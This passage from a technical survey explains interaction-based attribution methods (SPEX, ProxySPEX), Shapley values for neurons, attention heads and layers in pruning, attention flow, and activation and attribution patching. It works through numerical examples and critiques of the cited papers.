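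Kang and colleagues report that SPEX improves on additive methods by up to about 20%, which matches the result on the longest reviews, where R² rises from 0.59 to 0.71. The gain is much larger for short HotpotQA inputs and smaller for long DROP passages. On short inputs, methods that list every group do about as well as SPEX. For example, a version of Faith-Shap with Banzhaf weights and groups of up to three words reached an R² of 0.98 on reviews of 16 to 31 words.

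For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 nonzero coefficients, fewer than the number of words. The fit leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, so the other coefficients may not all be zero.

People have marked the sentences that each HotpotQA answer requires, so the results can also be checked against human judgement. SPEX's top groups matched these sentences better than the top groups from competing interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest group of three consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

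Kang and colleagues also tried a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

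One direct check of SPEX's scores used Llama-3.2-3B, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence. That sentence, a remark about not having stretched, should have made the right answer easier, but deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports SPEX's scores for single words, but it doesn't test the interactions.

### Reading interactions from decision trees

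Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions until its R² exceeded 0.9. They then took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the smaller groups this produced also had coefficients among the largest.

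ProxySPEX keeps or masks each unit at random and records the model's output. It then fits gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might first split on whether "never" is present and then, in each branch, on whether "fails" is present. The fitting algorithm picks splits greedily, so a word that matters by itself tends to be picked first, and later splits then find groups that contain it.

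The parity coefficients of a finished tree can be computed exactly from its structure. At a leaf, the empty group's coefficient is the leaf's value. At a split on word i, each group has one coefficient from the "absent" branch and one from the "present" branch. The group's combined coefficient is half their sum, and the coefficient of the group with i added is half their difference, absent minus present.

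Suppose a tree predicts 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent, and −1 otherwise. The coefficient of "fails" is 1 when "never" is absent and −1 when "never" is present. Half the sum of these two values is 0, which is the coefficient for "fails" alone, and half their difference is 1, which is the coefficient for the pair. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 are usually enough. It can also re-estimate them by regression on the same outputs.

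Greedy fitting could easily miss the tree in this example, because neither word predicts anything alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations, where boosted trees did poorly when effects came from ten random groups of five and not from any smaller groups.

ProxySPEX was tested on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and a dataset that combined images and captions. It was allowed between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n units, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. Its fit was on average 15% to 25% better than that of LASSO, the sparse additive regression that ContextCite also uses. Removing the units that ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO selected.

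ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fit on the reviews and captions with about a tenth of the runs. The time savings were smaller, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees also takes time. For the question-answering tests, the main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters but the appendix lists one with three billion, so anyone repeating the tests will have to choose a model.

### Why SHAP's fit falls below zero

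Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because its R² can be negative, which means it can predict worse than a method that ignores the mask and always predicts the average output. Kang and colleagues did report many negative values, but partly because of the choice of test masks.

The test keeps each unit with probability one half, so the weights of the best additive fit over these masks are the Banzhaf values, as with ContextCite's random deletions. KernelSHAP weights coalitions very differently. With 20 tokens, it puts about 30% of its weight on texts with only one token present or only one missing, which make up one in 26,000 random masks.

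In the three-word game, adding up the Shapley values predicts 0 for the empty coalition plus 1 for each word present, which gives an R² of −0.36 on the eight coalitions. The Banzhaf values, 0.75 for each word, give an R² of 0.17 with the best-fitting constant. Almost all of this difference in R² comes from the constant. The Shapley model's average prediction is 1.5, but the average of v is only 0.375. Lowering every Shapley prediction by the difference between these averages raises its R² to 0.15.

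The same offset can occur in any game, because the average prediction of the Shapley model always lies halfway between v(∅) and v(N). If this midpoint differs from the true average by more than one standard deviation of the outputs, R² is negative. A random mask of a long text nearly always removes about half the words, so the outputs may vary little, in which case the same offset lowers R² more. This could explain part of the fall to −17.31 on the longest reviews.

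Estimation noise probably contributes there too, but it is less likely to have caused the −1.09 on short HotpotQA inputs, because the budget of model runs was larger than the number of coalitions for inputs of up to 14 sentences.

The negative values are therefore a good reason not to predict the output on half-masked text by adding up Shapley values. They don't show that the Shapley values are wrong as a division of the total effect. An additive model with Banzhaf weights suits the prediction task better, but in the three-word game it still misses the double negative. Both kinds of score can be calculated from parity coefficients:

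Banzhaf value of i = −2 F({i})

Shapley value of i = −2 Σ F(T) / |T|, over groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members

Neither formula includes the coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails", because the pair has two members. This coefficient, the largest term in the game, therefore does not affect any word's score.

### One number per pair

Pair scores can also miss three-way interactions. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a model that computes the XOR of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Random bits replace absent inputs, so v is 1/2 until all three inputs are present, when it becomes 0 or 1. As a game, this is a three-way AND in which the full group adds 1/2 or −1/2, so the Möbius coefficients of all single inputs and pairs are zero.

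They prove that some indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero in this game. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, give each pair 1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. People often read a positive score as synergy, where each feature depends on the other for its effect, and a negative score as redundancy, where the features duplicate each other. Here the sign changes with the output, even though the model always combines its inputs in the same way.

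The zeros appear only if the index also scores groups of three. Such an index gives the triple its full effect of 1/2 or −1/2, so the effect is lost only if the report leaves out the triples. If the index scores groups of at most two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of the triple's effect, as in an example by Dhamdhere and colleagues, so each pair scores ±1/6. Faith-Shap gives each pair half the effect, or ±1/4.

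Aghilar and colleagues instead propose three scores per feature. They measure how much adding the feature reduces the model's error in every possible context. The scores are the smallest reduction, the largest reduction and the reduction when the feature is alone.

- Uniqueness = smallest gain
- Redundancy = gain alone − smallest gain
- Synergy = largest gain − gain alone

The next table applies these definitions to XOR and to earlier games. For every game except XOR, it treats a rise in v as an equal fall in error.

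| Game | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way XOR | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Three-way AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the Shapley value, the new scores distinguish the OR, AND and Sum games, although a single Möbius coefficient does too. The new scores don't distinguish the three-way AND from the game in which any two of three players are enough, even though losing one player destroys the whole value in the first and changes nothing in the second.

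Some of the apparent advantage also comes from measuring error instead of output. If the Shapley interaction index used the reduction in error too, it would give every pair in the XOR game 1/4, whatever the output. The sign would then no longer change, and three scores would not be needed to achieve this.

Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as an exact result for three-way XOR, not a universal impossibility. They extend the argument to games with no Möbius effects below groups of three. The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found doesn't rule out such games in language models, because Butler and colleagues measured it with parity coefficients. All seven nonempty groups in the XOR game have parity coefficients of the same size, 1/16, so the game counts as perfectly hierarchical by that measure.

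Aghilar and colleagues report that, on small networks trained on XOR, their method recovered up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores did. The theorem predicts only a factor of two for the Shapley interaction index, 1/2 against 1/4. The larger figure may come from averaging positive and negative pair scores that cancel. A second, more informative test used synthetic data with a known structure. The estimated uniqueness correlated at 0.98 with the true values, and a related synergy score for pairs correlated at 0.91.

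Each score depends on the contexts that give the smallest or largest gain, so exact values require testing every coalition. If only some coalitions are sampled, any error makes the smallest gain too high or the largest too low, which overstates uniqueness and understates synergy. Aghilar and colleagues could test every coalition in an experiment on ten attention heads, but a long prompt has too many coalitions to test them all.

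If only a few tokens are suspected of acting in combination, an analyst can replace the summary with their joint effect in each context, such as the 4 and the 7 for "never" and "fails".

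## Shapley values for neurons, attention heads and layers

When the players are neurons, attention heads or layers, each coalition defines a copy of the model with the components outside the coalition disabled. The analyst usually wants to know how much a component contributes to a whole task, so v is normally this copy's accuracy on a dataset or a score based on its perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

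A score for a whole dataset can hide a head's effects on individual examples. Accuracy is an average over examples, so by linearity a head's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its values on each example. A head that corrects some answers and makes equally many others wrong gets a value of zero, just like a head that does nothing.

Computing each value of v now requires running the model on the whole dataset, and many coalitions leave the model too damaged to do the task at all. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these damaged models.

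### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made the calculation practical for large networks. The players were the 17,216 convolutional filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The paper calls each filter a neuron, and each responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. To remove a filter, Ghorbani and Zou replaced its output with its average over a set of validation images, although they call this "zeroing out". They didn't retrain the network afterward.

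The algorithm runs permutation sampling in reverse, removing filters from the full network in a random order and crediting each filter with the drop in accuracy its removal causes. Two shortcuts make the computation practical.

The first is truncation. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops working through the order and gives every remaining filter zero credit. This cuts the computation by almost a factor of ten.

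The second shortcut comes from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in few plays. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only the 100 most important filters, so they computed a confidence interval for each filter's score and kept sampling only the filters whose interval contained the 100th-highest score. On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, this took about a tenth as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

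Inception-v3 relied heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. Shapley values also identified important filters better than neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to internal units. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 20% after removing the ten filters ranked highest by Shapley value and 64% after removing the ten ranked highest by conductance.

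Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to improve a gender classifier. They scored each filter by its contribution to the classifier's accuracy on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small drop in performance on the original test data.

A recent application uses the scores to protect filters instead of removing them. Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) scores the filters after each task, with the same average-output baseline and shortcuts, and freezes the weights of the top scorers so that later tasks can change only the other filters.

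On ImageNet-1k split into ten tasks, a network trained this way reached 41.3% accuracy at telling apart all the classes it had been trained on so far, compared with 40.2% for DyTox, which stores 20,000 old images for retraining. With 50 tasks, the figures were 25.6% and 24.5%. These comparisons cover complete training methods, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the Shapley ranking and how much from freezing filters, however they are chosen.

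### What truncation assumes

Truncation assumes that a component contributes nothing once the network's accuracy has fallen below the threshold. This is wrong if removing a harmful component would bring accuracy back above the threshold, and the recovery goes unmeasured because the algorithm has already stopped evaluating that order. The credits from each order also add up only to the drop in accuracy before truncation, which is less than v(N) − v(∅) if removing the remaining components would have lowered accuracy further.

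Some versions stop removing components much earlier. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) stops in each order once half the attention heads are gone, whatever the accuracy, to favour the effect a head has when most of the network is present.

This changes what the scores measure. Suppose two heads in a large model form an OR game, so that performance falls by 1 only when both are removed. A head gets the credit if it is the second of the two to be removed. Over complete orders, this happens half the time. Among the head's removals in the first half of the order, it happens only a quarter of the time, because the other head has usually not been removed yet. The table gives the average credit per head for the three two-player games.

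| Game | Shapley value | Stopping halfway | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| AND | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Stopping halfway gives scores midway between the Shapley value and occlusion. That may help with pruning, which aims to shrink a network without losing performance, because one of two duplicate heads is dispensable. But the scores no longer divide the total effect among the heads.

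### Heads in a multilingual model

Held and Yang wanted to find heads that help a multilingual model in one language and hurt it in others. They fine-tuned XLM-R, which has 144 heads, on English data only, using two tasks. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages. In the other task, it labels each word's part of speech, in 13 languages. The value function was accuracy on 512 examples in a given language, and they set the output of absent heads to zero.

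They then removed every head whose score was reliably negative, without retraining. On XNLI they removed four to nine heads per language, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average. In part-of-speech labelling, seven languages had no reliably negative heads. Chinese had 18, and removing them raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%.

Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, so not all of that last gain depended on the scores. But on XNLI, random removal lowered accuracy for almost every language, so the scores mattered there. Removing heads according to an older ranking based on gradient size mostly left accuracy unchanged. Held and Yang point out that gradient size measures how sensitive the model is to a head, but not whether the head helps or hurts.

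Computing the Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient ranking, or several days on one graphics processor. Pruning by Shapley values preserved only 0.6 points more accuracy than pruning by gradients on average across all pruning levels, but 12.2 points more when 44% of the heads remained. Gradients did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, though both models were then close to guessing. Stopping every order halfway may have contributed to the gradients' advantage there, because the Shapley scores contain no information about such small coalitions.

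The fifth head in layer six had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative score for the other 14 languages. In an example sentence pair, it linked the endings of two Swahili verb forms that both mean "I live", which suggests a role in Swahili grammar. Other evidence is less clear. Heads often attend to separator tokens when their function doesn't apply to the input, and this head did so throughout the sentence for 56% of Swahili inputs, compared with 41% in other languages. Held and Yang suggest that it detects a rare Swahili pattern and mostly adds noise elsewhere.

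### Layers as players

A transformer can skip a layer by passing the residual stream on unchanged, so whole layers can also be players. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* why testing layers one at a time isn't enough. The table gives a language model's perplexity on a sample of books after they removed one or two layers.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
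| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Layer 27 is the best single layer to remove, but the best pair to remove is layers 10 and 11. Removing layer 27 and then retesting the remaining layers can't find this pair, because layer 27 is already gone.

Ding and colleagues measure the perplexity of a sample of pruned models, with the same number of models for each chosen number of remaining layers. They then train a small neural network to predict, from the list of layers kept, the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. Computing Shapley values from this network's predictions takes very little time, and they remove the layers with the lowest values.

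These values can't fully solve the problem in the table. A ranking that removes layer 27 first can't select layers 10 and 11 as the pair to remove, whatever scores it uses. The small network could be used to search for the best pair directly, but the method reduces its predictions to one number per layer.

The ranking still works well in practice. The next table compares it with SLEB by perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. SLEB removes one layer at a time and retests the rest after each removal.

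| Layers removed | Llama-2-7B, SLEB | Llama-2-7B, Shapley | Llama-3-8B, SLEB | Llama-3-8B, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 38.1 | 126.9 | 304.5 |

Shapley values did better in six of the eight comparisons. They did much worse with 12 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, but in the same setting they did better than SLEB on two other sets of text.

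Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, keep every layer but delete individual weights, removing more from layers with low scores. Their value function is one divided by perplexity. They score each layer with a sliding window, as in the method for prompts, so each coalition omits only a few neighbouring layers. By their count, a model with 32 layers and a window of five requires 512 coalitions instead of about four billion.

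The scores then set each layer's share of deleted weights. If the overall target is ρ, layer t loses

ρₜ = ρ − aₜ + average of a, where aₜ = 2λ(φₜ − φ_min) / (φ_max − φ_min)

With λ = 0.1, the share of weights removed is 20 percentage points higher in the least important layer than in the most important one. The formula rescales the scores, so only their order and relative spacing matter.

Uneven deletion helped most when the pruning was severe. When Wanda, a standard method for choosing which weights to delete, removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights evenly, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 70.84. With uneven deletion based on the Shapley scores, it rose only to 34.95. At 50%, the two results were almost the same, at 7.09 and 7.06. With a stronger method, SparseGPT, uneven deletion was worse on one model, OPT-2.7B, with a perplexity of 12.98 compared with 12.06 for even deletion.

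Sun and colleagues also compared the window with an estimator that draws coalitions from the whole range. The window did slightly better, with a perplexity of 7.06 against 7.11 for LLaMA-7B with Wanda, so a closer approximation to the Shapley value isn't necessarily better for pruning. They describe the method as robust to the window's size, and it was in most settings. But when they deleted the smallest weights of OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 525 with a window of three layers, 308 with five and 662 with seven.

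### Fitting a surrogate to random ablations

A regression can score all the components from one set of damaged models. COAR, short for component attribution via regression, comes from Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. It repeatedly ablates a small random share of a model's components, records the output for one example and fits

v(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ over the members of S

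The weight wᵢ is component i's score. Shah and colleagues test the scores in image classifiers and language models by checking how well the fitted linear model predicts the output after new random ablations. The method is ContextCite's procedure applied to components, except that ContextCite removes half the players on average and penalises large weights.

The scores depend on the fraction of components removed. If each component is absent independently with probability α, the best-fitting wᵢ is the component's average marginal contribution over coalitions drawn the same way. When α = 1/2, this average is the Banzhaf value. When α = 0.1, each head in the OR game gets 0.1 and each head in the AND game gets 0.9, close to the occlusion scores of 0 and 1. A small α keeps the model working, but duplicate components are then rarely absent together.

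A linear fit can't represent this dependence between components. Butler and colleagues therefore applied ProxySPEX, their tree-based method for finding interactions, to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from the MMLU benchmark, 120 to compute the scores and the rest for testing.

The model has 32 layers of 32 heads. The researchers treated layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate games, each with 96 heads as players and the other 29 layers left intact. For each game, they zeroed the outputs of 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the accuracy for each set, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor. They then searched the fitted function for the best set of heads to keep at a given size, instead of ranking heads one by one.

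At equal levels of pruning, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX kept more test accuracy than those chosen by LASSO, the sparse linear fit. They also beat the best of 5,000 random sets. This held in all three layer ranges and at all three pruning levels, so it is unlikely to be luck, even though each test question accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy. Interactions evidently contain information useful for choosing which heads to keep.

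Butler and colleagues also found that interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the fitted function in later layers. This might reflect how the heads work together, but the ablation itself creates some interaction. After zeroing heads, they multiplied the layer's remaining output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. Removing a head therefore amplifies the others in its layer, and by more when few are left. They used the same rescaling in every layer range, so it can't explain the trend by itself, but later layers may be more sensitive to it.

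### Why good pruning is weak evidence about mechanism

Pruning a model only requires finding components it can do without, whereas explaining its mechanism requires knowing what each component computes and which others use the result. A head with a low score could do nothing, duplicate other heads, or be a backup that becomes active only when another head fails. Pruning can treat these three cases alike until too many duplicates have been removed, but they are different mechanisms.

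An experiment with adversarial images illustrates the gap. These images contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Ghorbani and Zou scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped such an attack succeed. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. But they acknowledge that a new attack designed with knowledge of the missing filters would still work. The filters this attack relied on were therefore only part of what made the network vulnerable.

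Pruning heads by scores with no clear connection to the model's output can still work better than pruning them at random. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a coalition's value as the joint entropy of its heads' attention patterns, which measures how much the heads' most-attended positions vary across examples and doesn't depend on the model's answers. Pruning the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random heads. When up to about 12% of heads were pruned, random pruning was sometimes better.

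A head's score is its entropy plus half its mutual information with each other head in the layer. By the paper's own Möbius formula, the second term should be subtracted. This is a serious error because it raises a head's score when it duplicates others.

Bouchaffra also reports that almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shares 6.215 units of information, and takes this as evidence of uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. Any two heads would get this value if each produced a different pattern on every example, whatever their relationship. Beating random pruning is therefore weak evidence for a score, and comparing it with occlusion or a gradient ranking is much more informative.

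### Splitting a head into query, key and value

Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling, when the game has only a few components. An attention head uses three kinds of vector. The query describes what kind of information is relevant to the current token, the keys describe what kind each token contains, and the values hold the information that the head can copy. The match between query and keys sets the attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

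Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these as three players, Q, K and V. They run the model on a clean prompt and a counterfactual one. Players in the coalition use their clean activations and the others use their counterfactual ones. With S for a coalition's value, the Shapley value of the query is

φ_Q = 1/3 (S_Q − S_∅) + 1/6 (S_QK − S_K) + 1/6 (S_QV − S_V) + 1/3 (S_QKV − S_KV)

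The formulas for K and V are analogous. Eight coalitions give exact scores.

Suppose a head gives the right name an attention weight of 0.9 when both query and key are clean, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the name contributes 10 when V is clean and 0 when it isn't. Then S_QKV is 9, S_V, S_QV and S_KV are all 1, and the other four values are 0. Q and K each get 8/3 and V gets 11/3, for a total of 9. Occlusion scores would be 8 for Q, 8 for K and 9 for V. These add up to 25, almost three times the total effect, because the head multiplies its weights by its values.

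Saurez and colleagues base their value function on the head's output rather than the model's output. They pass the two possible answers through the model separately, take the difference between the resulting last-layer vectors, and measure how far the head's output points in that direction. This captures the head's direct contribution towards the answer, but not its effect through later components.

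Saurez and colleagues measured every head at the final position. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they found that the query dominated in name mover heads and the key in S-inhibition heads. The first result fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention. The scores are harder to interpret for duplicate token and previous token heads, because those heads do their known work at earlier positions in the sentence.

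### Attention flow

One attempt to avoid the heavy computation of Shapley values was to show that a score that is easier to compute, attention flow, is already a Shapley value. Attention flow treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes running from the input tokens through each layer to the output. A standard algorithm finds the maximum flow, and a token's score is how much of that flow passes through it.

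Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, take the tokens in one layer as players and the total flow through a coalition as its value. Their proof has three steps:

1. Tokens in the same layer have no connections between them, so blocking one doesn't change the flow through the others.
2. A token therefore adds the same amount to every coalition, namely its own flow.
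3. The average of a constant is that constant, so the token's flow is its Shapley value.

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) reject the first step because tokens in the same layer may have to share limited capacity later in the network. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same node, but only 0.5 can leave that node. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, and both together can supply no more. This is the OR game scaled down by half, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. The maximum-flow algorithm might instead send everything through one token, which would violate symmetry.

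Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a coalition's value as the sum of its members' flows. In the example, each token then gets 0.5, for a total of 1, although only 0.5 can reach the output. They acknowledge that the theorem is now trivial, since any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's value is the sum of its members' numbers.

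Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that occlusion scores can't be Shapley values outside degenerate cases. The Sum game is a counterexample, since both scores are 1/2. Their own flow game would be another, because each token would add the same amount to every coalition.

A Shapley value is therefore a good attribution only if the game is the right one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, though they think it reflects the model's confidence. But attention weights show only how much a head draws from each position, not what it copies or what the MLPs do with it.

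They nevertheless suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer. They base this on the null player axiom, which guarantees only that a token gets a score of zero if it never changes the total flow. Testing whether the token still affects the answer requires changing its activation and running the model.

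## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt while replacing one component's activation with the activation it had on another prompt. If the output changes, then the output depends on something that differs between the two activations. Each test takes a separate run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients instead. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and researchers have since developed several methods to detect or correct the errors.

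### Patching between two prompts

Take the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a counterfactual prompt that should continue with "John". Let v be the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts, storing every component's activations and both values of v.
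2. For noising, run the clean prompt again with one component's counterfactual activation, and record how much v falls.
3. For denoising, run the counterfactual prompt again with one component's clean activation, and record how much v rises.

Suppose v is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual prompt. If patching a name mover head's counterfactual activation into the clean run lowers v to 2.5, the head's noising effect is 1.5. If patching its clean activation into the counterfactual run raises v to −3, its denoising effect is 1. These effects are the head's occlusion and added-alone scores, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline, so they can differ when components interact.

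Each direction takes one run per component in addition to the first two runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this makes 146 forward passes for one direction and 290 for both. Finding the positions in the prompt where each head has an effect takes more runs. The prompt has 14 tokens, but the two versions are identical before the second name, and a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Patching can therefore only have an effect at the last five positions, which means 720 patched runs per direction.

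The choice of counterfactual limits what the scores can show, because a component with the same activation on both prompts always scores zero. Previous token heads, for example, play their known role just after the first "John", where this pair of prompts doesn't differ. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) swap the two names throughout the sentence, so these activations differ too. The counterfactual also affects what the task is. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name.

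### A linear estimate of every effect

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all components together. Write a for a component's clean activation and a′ for its counterfactual one. Taylor's theorem gives

v(a′) = v(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇v(a) + higher-order terms

where ∇v(a) is the gradient of v at the clean activation. Dropping the higher-order terms treats v as a straight line between the two activations:

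noising effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∇v, with the gradient from the clean run

denoising effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∇v, with the gradient from the counterfactual run

One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The noising estimates therefore take two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many components there are. Adding the denoising estimates takes one more backward pass.

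The method extends to edges, the connections between components. A component's input from the residual stream contains each earlier component's output as a separate term. Patching the edge from i to j replaces i's term in j's input and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. If hⱼ is j's input, then

noising effect of the edge ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂v/∂hⱼ

The same three passes cover all the edges, because each estimate combines two vectors already stored. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Patching each one separately on 100 prompt pairs would take over three million runs, but they estimated all the effects on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

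### A sigmoid moved from 5 to 0

An attention head that attends to only two tokens gives the first a weight of σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid of z, where z is the first token's attention score minus the second's. Suppose v equals this weight, and z is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one.

| Method | Change in v |
|---|---|
| Exact change | −0.493 |
| Gradient at 5 | −0.033 |
| Gradient at 0 | −1.25 |
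| Average of these two gradients | −0.642 |
| One second-order step from 5 | −0.115 |
| Five second-order steps from 5 | −0.489 |
| Average of gradients at five points between 5 and 0 | −0.494 |

At 5 the sigmoid is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0066, and multiplying this slope by −5 gives an estimate about 15 times too small. At 0 the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25, and the estimate is two and a half times too large. The noising and denoising estimates differ by a factor of almost 40, even though there is only one component and its exact effect is the same size in both directions.

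A second-order correction adds half the curvature times the squared distance. The curvature at 5 is about −0.0066, so the correction is −0.082, which removes only a small part of the error. At 0 the curvature is zero, so the estimate stays at −1.25.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

The exact change equals the distance times the average slope along the way:

v(a′) − v(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇v(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

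Here t runs from 0 at the clean activation to 1 at the counterfactual one. In the sigmoid example, the average slope at 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 is 0.0987, and multiplying it by −5 gives −0.494.

Integrated gradients applies this formula to several parts that move from their clean to their counterfactual values at the same rate. Each part's score is the distance it moves times its average slope. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the total change in v.

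Integrated gradients follows from the Shapley value if we cut each part's change into thousands of tiny slices and add the slices of all the parts in random order. By the time a fraction t of the slices has been added, nearly every part is about a fraction t of the way to its new value, so almost every order stays close to the straight line that integrated gradients follows. Each slice contributes its length times the slope at that point, so each part's slices add up to its integrated gradient. This total is the Aumann–Shapley value, the continuous version of the Shapley value for players that can join gradually.

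The two values can still differ. Suppose x and y both go from 0 to 1. If v = xy, both methods give each input 1/2. If v = x²y, the Shapley values are still 1/2, because x²y equals xy when each input is either 0 or 1. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y, because it depends on the gradients between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Wang distinguish two uses of integrated gradients in circuit analysis. Moving one head while keeping everything else clean recovers that head's exact patching effect, given enough steps. This requires a backward pass for every step of every head, which they estimate would take 25 days on one processor for a single task on Llama-3.1-8B. Moving everything together takes only a few passes, but it divides a joint change among the parts and doesn't measure each part's separate effect.

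Mueller and colleagues credit the popular method EAP-IG to Hanna and colleagues (2024). The method moves the model's input from one prompt to the other, usually in five steps, and averages the gradient for each edge. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the edge's activations on the two prompts. Internal activations seldom move in a straight line when the input does, so the scores for internal edges need not add up exactly. A variant interpolates the internal activations directly, layer by layer, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

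### Edge attribution patching in 2023

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. They compared EAP with ACDC, a program that prunes edges using exact activation patching. They tested how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand for three tasks: IOI, completing a Python docstring, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt.

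EAP separated circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, but its scores agreed only weakly with the effects measured by real patching. On the docstring task, the R² between the estimated and exact effects was 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. However, the slope nearly equals the correlation (√0.27 = 0.52), so the two sets of scores had about the same spread, and the low slope reflects scatter more than a general overestimate.

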